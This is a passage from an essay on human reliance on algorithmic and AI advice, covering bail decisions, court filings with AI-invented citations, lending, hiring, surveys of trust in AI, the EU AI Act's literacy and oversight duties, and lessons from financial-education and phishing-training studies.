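Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Camner McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that adding a recommendation changed decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendant. Albright suggests that the recommendation changed the consequences of leniency for judges, perhaps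 because a judge could point to it if the decision turned out badly.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing a competitive election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. A researcher who saw only the rise in agreement might have concluded that the judges had come to trust the algorithm.

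People sometimes override an algorithm because they have a different goal. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac studied risk scores that Virginia gave judges for sentencing. The scores affected sentences, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend but whom many judges consider less to blame. These judges may have understood the risk, in which case a lesson about when the algorithm errs would not have changed their decisions.

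Laboratory experiments mostly leave out motives such as mercy and fear of bad press, because participants earn money or points for correct answers and nobody blames them for a mistake. Under the measures used in those experiments, a judge who departed from the AI's advice for either reason would count as relying on it inappropriately.

### Court filings with invented citations

Courts also deal with AI errors that other people failed to catch. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a fast-growing public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material an AI made up, usually a citation to a case that doesn't exist.

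| Date | Decisions worldwide | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| May 2026 | 1,398 | Charlotin |
| October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |

The first figure is from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and the last is from Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Slightly later in October, Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) counted 2,203 decisions, 1,264 of them from 2026. The other 939 were from earlier years, over 200 more than the database listed at the end of 2025. Charlotin evidently keeps finding older decisions, so the total for 2026 will probably rise too.

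Vaquill's count includes 1,492 decisions from the United States. People representing themselves filed the material in 885 of these and lawyers in 587. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by 12 October. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up the 129 firms and offices behind 114 of the earlier cases and found that half had only one lawyer and another 40% had no more than 25.

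Penalties vary widely. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries involving lawyers and a monetary penalty in 158. The median monetary penalty was $3,000, and the largest was about $110,000. Many other decisions, especially those about people without lawyers, contain only a warning.

In 933 of the matters that Demir counted, someone cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. These errors are harder to catch than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read the case as well as confirm that it exists. Even a lookup could once have wrongly confirmed an invented case. After a New York judge attached an invented decision to a sanctions order in 2023, the two main US legal databases briefly included its full text, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

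Demir's own experiment shows one way such errors can arise. He gave ten models passages from court opinions and asked which of several rulings each passage cited. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he replaced the right ruling with a similar one, so that the correct answer was "none of these". The six models that generate text still picked a ruling in 38% to 86% of those questions. A lawyer can understand that an AI is likely to offer something when the right authority is missing. But it is hard to recognise when this is happening, because a lawyer who already knew that no suitable case existed wouldn't need to ask.

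### Knowing about invented cases and checking for them

Lawyers have had ample warning about AI errors since 2023, but they still submit court filings that contain them. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had rules on using AI and had trained over 200 staff. When he learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate description of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

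He had clearly heard of AI errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports another case, in which a Delaware judge faulted three lawyers for a brief with invented authorities. One of them said he had received the brief at the last minute. His account would fit the laboratory evidence that people in a hurry can pass on an AI's errors even when they know about its weaknesses.

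Charlotin's database contains only failures, so it can't show that training lawyers doesn't work. A lawyer who learned about invented citations, checked every case and removed the fake ones never appears in it. Even an excellent course would seem to have failed whenever one of its graduates made a mistake.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that people who represent themselves in court lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. A one-sentence warning about invented citations could help them, provided it comes with a free way to look up cases. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) found no research on whether they could also judge an AI's legal arguments.

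### Why the count is not an error rate

The number of recorded cases depends on three quantities:

recorded cases = *N* × *e* × *r*

Here *N* is the number of filings prepared with AI, *e* is the share that contain such an error, and *r* is the share of those errors that a court notices and that end up in the database. A thousand recorded cases could come from 50,000 filings if 4% had errors and half of those were recorded, or from a million filings if 1% had errors and a tenth of those were recorded.

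The trend is ambiguous for the same reason. If the number of AI-assisted filings tripled and courts caught twice the share of errors, the count would rise sixfold with no change in how careful people are. If people also made errors half as often, the count would still triple.

*N* has certainly grown. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran an AI-text detector on a random sample of 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from US federal courts. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the published test of the detector's accuracy didn't include legal text. But the detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints in the sample from before AI tools were common, so false alarms on legal text seem rare. It is less clear how much AI text the detector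 misses.

Dividing Charlotin's count by these figures would be wrong even if the detector were perfect, because complaints are only one kind of filing and the detector looks for AI prose. It would miss someone who used AI to find cases but wrote the document themselves, and it could flag someone who wrote the argument themselves and asked AI to improve the wording. An experiment avoids this problem because the researchers know how many people used AI. In Schwarcz and colleagues' trial, law students left 11 instances of invented material in about 250 assignments that they did with o1-preview, though this rate applies to students and an old model.

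Selection also makes outcomes hard to interpret. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined complaints that people without lawyers had written freely instead of on a standard form. Courts dismissed 61.1% of those that looked AI-written and 53.6% of the rest, although the first group contained more citations. AI may have made the complaints worse, but it also makes suing easier, and some of these people might otherwise have given up on a weak case. The share of federal civil cases brought by people without lawyers rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% after it. To learn whether AI helps or harms these litigants, researchers would need to know how the same cases would have gone without it.

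### Loans and hiring

Lenders face the same gap in their records as bail judges. A bank finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so it can check a loan officer's decision to approve someone the algorithm recommended rejecting, but not a decision to reject someone the algorithm recommended approving. Suppose an officer does each of these ten times, and one of the ten extra borrowers defaults. The overrides look excellent in the bank's records, but if all ten of the rejected applicants would have repaid, the officer has replaced ten good borrowers with nine good ones and a bad one.

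This feedback can also mislead loan officers, because they see the bad loans they made but not the good loans they turned down. Experience alone will therefore tend to make them more cautious. The algorithm can have the same problem if the bank trains it only on people who received loans.

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams used a randomised experiment, as researchers did in Dane County, to compare car loans that an algorithm underwrote with those that people underwrote. The algorithm's loans were more profitable and defaulted less often. This suggests that lenders could gain from relying on algorithms more, but it doesn't show whether an officer who sees the algorithm's recommendation and can overrule it does better or worse than the algorithm alone.

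Hiring provides more direct evidence on overrides, and there too employers never learn how rejected applicants would have performed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that managers who often overrode a hiring algorithm hired worse employees. Together with the bail results, this suggests that experienced people overrule algorithms too often, at least when both are predicting how somebody will behave. Berger and colleagues similarly found in laboratory data that people lean towards their own first answer. The consultants whom GPT-4 misled are an exception, but they were looking at a persuasive argument, which a risk score doesn't provide.

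### Investors with automated advice

Investment records show a return for every portfolio, whether or not its owner followed advice, but investors choose whether to use an automated adviser. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi studied a tool that recommends how to rebalance a portfolio. Before adopting it, its users already had more money invested, traded more and earned better returns for the risk they took than investors who didn't adopt it. Anyone who simply compared the two groups would have attributed this existing advantage to the tool.

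The researchers therefore also compared the same investors' results before and after they adopted the tool. The effect depended on how many stocks they owned. Those with fewer than five became more diversified, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. Those with more than ten traded more, but their average performance didn't change.

The first group did better than the savers in Choi and colleagues' pension experiment, for whom an AI's advice had no detectable benefit. A portfolio of three stocks is poorly diversified, and a program can correct that without knowing much about the owner, but the right amount of pension risk depends on facts that the savers were never asked for. An investor deciding whether to follow a diversification tool would therefore learn more from counting the stocks they already own than from the tool's average record.

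## Surveys of users and the effects of AI literacy laws

Researchers can use surveys to ask people what they believed about an AI when they relied on it, which records of real decisions rarely show. The answers depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. The European Union and many courts now require people who use AI at work to learn something about it or to check its output, but people may follow these rules without changing how they use AI.

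### What users say about checking and mistakes

The largest recent survey, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI, 66% said they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information" at work, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

These figures include everyone who did not answer "never". When asked how often they relied on AI output without evaluating it, 34% of employees answered "never", 24% "rarely" and 42% something between "sometimes" and "very often". The 66% would therefore include someone who skipped one check in a year of daily use as well as someone who never checks anything. About a third had made mistakes at least sometimes. Employees were also asked about five careful habits, such as verifying output before using it, and on average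 about half practised them most of the time or always.

Skipping a check isn't always careless, either, because some errors are too minor or unlikely to justify the effort of checking. The survey didn't cover what was at stake or how likely the output was to be right, so its results can't be used to separate sensible reliance from over-reliance. It also didn't cover how often people made mistakes without AI, and respondents couldn't report mistakes they never noticed.

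Other surveys used different questions about checking AI output and found different rates. Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report*, a commercial survey of over 1,000 US workers, found that 35% rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. In the Reuters Institute's six-country *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a third of people said they consistently click through from AI search answers to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never do.

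Survey results can depend even more on who is counted than on the wording. According to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*, 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original sources. iMEdD Lab, a Greek journalism organisation, cites 4% from the same report. The two figures are compatible because the 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, and only about one person in ten uses chatbots for news. Both figures are self-reported. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 61% of participants never opened a link.

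### What users say about trust

The US public seems wary of information from AI. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 US adults how much of the time they could "trust the information generated by AI" (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). 3% answered "almost all of the time", 18% "most of the time", 49% "only some of the time" and 27% "hardly ever". Yet 51% had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier, and 20% had used it for medical advice.

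AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a summer poll of 1,036 US adults, asked how much people trust 15 sources of information about the government. AI chatbots came last, with 7% of respondents trusting them a great deal or quite a bit. 41% thought that the results of AI chat programs are rarely or never based on factual information, and only 20% found it easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

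Taken literally, "rarely or never" is far too pessimistic about the best current models, which get most ordinary questions right. But respondents may have been thinking of older models, fake pictures or political topics. The questions also measure trust in AI as a whole, so they can't show whether people know which answers to doubt. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, participants' average estimate of ChatGPT's accuracy was almost exactly right, but they misjudged which questions it would get wrong.

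People who say they know more about AI tend to trust it more. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 25% of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI trusted its information most or almost all of the time, compared with 12% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that people with AI training were almost twice as likely to trust AI as people without it. This doesn't show that training raises trust, because 70% of people with high incomes had received training, compared with 18% of those with low incomes, and people who already like AI may be more willing to take a course.

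The researchers compared their results in 17 countries with a survey from 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. The share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while trust in AI for work fell meaningfully in ten of the countries. The researchers suggest that people adjusted their expectations after encountering errors, which they call a healthy recalibration. They may be right, but the newer users could also be less enthusiastic than the early ones. A general fall in trust, like that of the patient who read about chatbot mistakes, also doesn't show that people have become better at choosing which answers to accept.

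### Trusting experts and asking AI

Researchers at Quinnipiac describe the gap between low trust and rising use as a contradiction, but a small set of interviews suggests a simpler explanation. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science for an hour or more each. The students compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering problems, one from a person and one from an AI, some of which were wrong. They first saw pairs without labels and then, in random order, one set with the correct labels and another with the labels swapped.

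The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, because experienced teachers know where students struggle. But they often avoided asking them because they feared looking incompetent or being a nuisance. They used AI even though they expected it to invent things and to be bad at mathematics. One student said, "I can check it privately without anyone judging me", and admitted to using AI more than was probably wise. Another said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

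The patient with a headache at two in the morning can also reasonably rely on a source they don't much trust if the alternatives are worse. A campaign to lower the patient's trust in chatbots might therefore change their use of chatbots less than opening a nurse line at night would.

Pal and colleagues propose that trust and reliance may operate independently in education. Eight interviews can't establish that, and the students described their own habits rather than being observed. Larger samples suggest a moderate link. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, trust in AI for work had a correlation of .46 with how often people used it, so trust accounted for about a fifth of the variation in use.

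"Reliance" also has a different meaning in these interviews, one that doesn't separate using an AI from accepting its answer. A student who asks an AI for help and then checks the answer has used it but may not have accepted what it said. Most surveys don't separate the two either. Half of US adults have researched something with AI, but that figure doesn't show how many believed the answer, looked it up elsewhere or ignored it.

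### The EU's AI literacy duty

Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the *EU AI Act* has required organisations to address their staff's AI literacy. It applies to providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and to deployers, which use them in their work. The Act defines AI literacy broadly, as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

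In July 2026, the EU rewrote the article in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends several parts of the Act.

| | Original Article 4 | Article 4 since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What organisations must do | Take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" | Take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" |
| Whose literacy | Staff and others who operate or use AI on the organisation's behalf | The same |
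| Level for each person | Not mentioned | No need to guarantee any specific level |
| What public bodies must do | Not mentioned | The European Commission and member states must help organisations comply, and the Commission must publish practical examples |

Both versions tell organisations to take account of people's knowledge and experience, the setting in which they will use the AI, and the people it will affect. The new version also asks the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, to recommend common objectives.

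In the law's preamble, the European Union says it made the change because strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and were a burden, particularly for small companies. The change is smaller than it may look, because an organisation that had to act only "to its best extent" never had to guarantee results. In its notice *EU AI Act* (2026), AI Campus, a publicly funded German learning platform, welcomes the fact that the duty remains mandatory.

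National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products meet EU rules, supervise and enforce the AI literacy duty. The EU's AI Office does not, according to Burges Salmon's *AI literacy European Commission publishes FAQ*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* reports that supervision was due to start on 3 August 2026. The amending law that removed the duty's stronger wording, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was published on 24 July and took effect three days later, a week before that date.

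Authorities have limited means of enforcing the AI literacy requirement in Article 4 of the EU AI Act. In a legal analysis of the original Act, Cabral (2025) points out that the Act's list of fines does not cover this article. An authority could use other powers, but it could not fine an organisation under the Act for neglecting AI literacy alone.

The duty covers a clinic receptionist who uses a chatbot to help answer messages, but not a patient who asks a chatbot about a headache at home, because the patient isn't using it on an organisation's behalf. It also doesn't require anyone to check whether staff learned anything. Under the Commission's guidance on the original wording, organisations need not measure employees' knowledge, although Burges Salmon notes that doing so may be useful. A company could comply by giving staff a course that tells them AI makes mistakes, which is much like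 the general warnings that Vicente and Matute tested with mixed results.

### A duty to guard against automation bias

Article 14 of the same Act is more specific. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in medical devices, hiring and credit decisions, to design them so that a person can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on the output, a tendency the article calls automation bias. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

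Article 14 comes closer than Article 4 to requiring a mental model of AI failure, because overseers must understand the limitations of the particular system they oversee. But it mentions only automation bias, or relying on AI too much, and not the opposite error of relying on it too little. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment already gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and a reminder about automation bias could have led them to give it even less.

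### What courts and bar bodies require of lawyers

Professional bodies have applied lawyers' existing duty of competence to AI. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, advises that lawyers need not become experts in generative AI but must reasonably understand the capabilities and limitations of the tools they use. They must also check the output, to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. This is close to the calculation of when a check is worth the effort, though the opinion gives no figures for it.

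Some judges have set a simpler rule, that lawyers must check what AI writes for them. In 2023, Judge Brantley Starr of a federal court in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked any AI-drafted language against reliable sources. Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania ordered lawyers to disclose their use of AI and certify that they had verified every citation. Other courts have decided against special rules. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a similar certificate in 2023 but dropped it in 2024, so lawyers there remain responsible for whatever they file under the existing rules.

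A certificate like this requires almost no knowledge of AI. A lawyer who looks up every case will find the invented ones, even without understanding why chatbots invent them. The rule is also easier to enforce than a duty to be AI-literate, because checking a citation is easier than checking what a lawyer understands. It is much less effective against real cases cited for something they don't support, unless the lawyer reads them. A lawyer can also sign a certificate without checking the cases, just as an employee can click through a course.

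Comparing the number of invented citations that each court reports wouldn't show whether such orders work, because a judge who worries enough to issue one probably also looks harder for invented citations. Researchers could avoid this bias by drawing random samples of filings from before and after each order and looking up every citation themselves. Old filings remain available, so researchers could still do this years later.

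### Measuring the effect of a duty

Surveys of how many people have completed AI training can't show whether a literacy duty works. Trained staff might accept the same wrong answers as before or, like the Estonian pupils, mainly become more likely to reject right ones. To find out, researchers need to see how staff respond to output that the researchers know to be right or wrong, before and after the duty takes effect, and compare them with similar staff who aren't yet under it.

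Comparing organisations that have AI rules with those that don't doesn't reliably show what the rules do. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 67% of employees who reported a ban on generative AI admitted to behaviour such as breaking rules or uploading sensitive information to public AI tools, compared with 56% of those with a policy to guide its use and 33% of those with no policy. Bans probably don't cause most of this difference, because employers may introduce them after problems come to light, and offices that never use AI have little need for a policy.

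Financial education and phishing training are older attempts to teach non-experts to make better decisions about things they can't fully judge. Laws or employers sometimes require this teaching, and researchers have measured what people did afterwards.

### What financial education achieved

Two large reviews of financial education reached different conclusions, the later one more positive. *Financial Literacy, Financial Education, and Downstream Financial Behaviors* (Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer, 2014) combined 201 studies and found that courses explained only 0.1% of the variation in people's financial behaviour. Even courses with many hours of teaching had negligible effects after 20 months. *Financial education affects financial knowledge and downstream behaviors* (Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues, 2022) combined 76 randomised experiments and found that education improved knowledge by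 about 0.2 standard deviations and behaviour by about 0.1.

The two estimates of the effect on behaviour are closer than they appear. If half the people in a study take a course, explaining 0.1% of the variation in behaviour corresponds to an improvement of about 0.06 standard deviations. The two reviews disagree more about whether the effects fade, since Kaiser and colleagues did not find the rapid decay that the earlier review reported.

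An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is small but has some value. Suppose half of a company's staff would check an important AI answer before acting on it. If a course shifted their behaviour by 0.1 standard deviations, about 54% would check. That could justify a cheap course, particularly if errors are expensive, but most of the people who didn't check before still wouldn't.

Some US states require high school students to take personal finance lessons, which resemble a legal duty more closely than voluntary courses do. Cole, Paulson and Shastry (2016) found that these requirements had no effect on people's later finances, although requirements to take more mathematics did help. But Urban and colleagues (2020) studied newer requirements in Georgia, Idaho and Texas and found that young people had higher credit scores and fell behind on fewer payments. The content and quality of the lessons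 may explain the difference. If so, that is discouraging for Article 4, which leaves both to each organisation.

The comparison has limits. A good lesson on debt stays correct because interest doesn't change how it works, but a lesson on where an AI fails can go out of date with the next update. On the other hand, people may choose a mortgage years after the lesson, while office workers can apply a lesson about AI the same afternoon and many times a week. The finding that knowledge improved about twice as much as behaviour probably carries over best, since participants in several AI experiments also knew about a weakness and accepted the error anyway.

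### What phishing training achieved

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers train staff to spot them and then send harmless fakes to see who clicks, so researchers know which messages were fake.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten fake phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a California hospital system over eight months (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025). Some of those who clicked saw training immediately. Trained employees failed the tests less often than untrained ones, but by less than two percentage points. Most people spent less than a minute on the training page. Employees also had to take a yearly security course, but those who had completed it recently were no better at avoiding the fakes than those who had completed it long before.

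An earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022), followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months. Optional training after an employee clicked on a phishing email didn't protect people and seemed to make them more likely to click later, possibly because it gave them a false sense of security. Warnings on suspicious emails helped. A button for reporting them also helped, because a few alert employees could protect everyone else.

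In some ways these trials are a better guide to Article 4 than financial education is, because they involve ordinary work, often compulsory training, and a few bad items among many harmless ones. An employee working through 80 emails is in a similar position to one working through 80 AI drafts. The result for the annual course is especially relevant, since a yearly online module is an obvious way to satisfy a literacy duty.

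Training people to use AI may be harder in other ways. Almost nobody loses anything by ignoring a phishing email, so training that makes people suspicious of everything still looks like a success if researchers count only clicks. With AI, that suspicion would lead people to reject many right answers. A phishing email also often contains a clue, such as a strange address, but a wrong AI answer can look exactly like a right one. AI is easier in one respect, because nobody deliberately redesigns its errors to get past the latest training.

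### A staggered roll-out

A company with many offices could test a course properly by introducing it in stages. For example, if 50 offices all used the same AI tool, the company could draw lots to decide which ten begin the course each month. Throughout the trial, it would add a few test items to everyone's work, some with correct AI output and some with errors, and record whether staff accept, check or reject them. A supervisor would correct each planted error before it does harm.

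For office *i* in month *t*, let *y* be the share of wrong answers that staff accept. Researchers can then estimate

*yᵢₜ* = *αᵢ* + *γₜ* + *βTᵢₜ* + error

Here *α* is the office's usual level, *γ* is whatever changed in every office that month, *T* is 0 before the office takes the course and 1 afterwards, and *β* is the effect of the course. The monthly term is needed because companies keep updating their AI models. If an update makes errors harder to spot, acceptance rises in all the offices at once, and someone who simply compared before and after would wrongly attribute the rise to the course. The researchers should repeat the calculation for right answers, to separate better judgement from general caution.

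Results from the first offices to take the course would also show how long its effects last, which the course trials with AI have hardly tested. By the fifth month, four months would have passed since their staff took the lesson. To see whether the effects last a year, the company would need to keep planting test items for longer.

Such a trial has to be large. If a course raises the share of staff who check from 50% to 54%, researchers need about 2,450 decisions with the course and another 2,450 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice they would need more, because people in the same office tend to behave alike.

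This would test a course, but a legal duty can fail even if good courses exist, because some organisations would have trained their staff anyway and others will ignore the duty or buy the cheapest module. If the duty led an extra 30% of organisations to provide a course that raises checking by four percentage points, the average effect across all organisations would be 1.2 points. Detecting that effect would take more than 27,000 decisions in each group.

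Article 4 took effect across the EU on a single day, so no EU organisations came under it later to serve as a comparison group. A national authority could still stagger enforcement. It can't inspect every organisation at once, so it could randomly choose the order in which it asks them what they have done about AI literacy. Researchers would then compare how staff handle planted errors in organisations the authority has already contacted and in those it hasn't. This would measure the effect of enforcement, which an authority can still change, rather than the effect of the law's existence.
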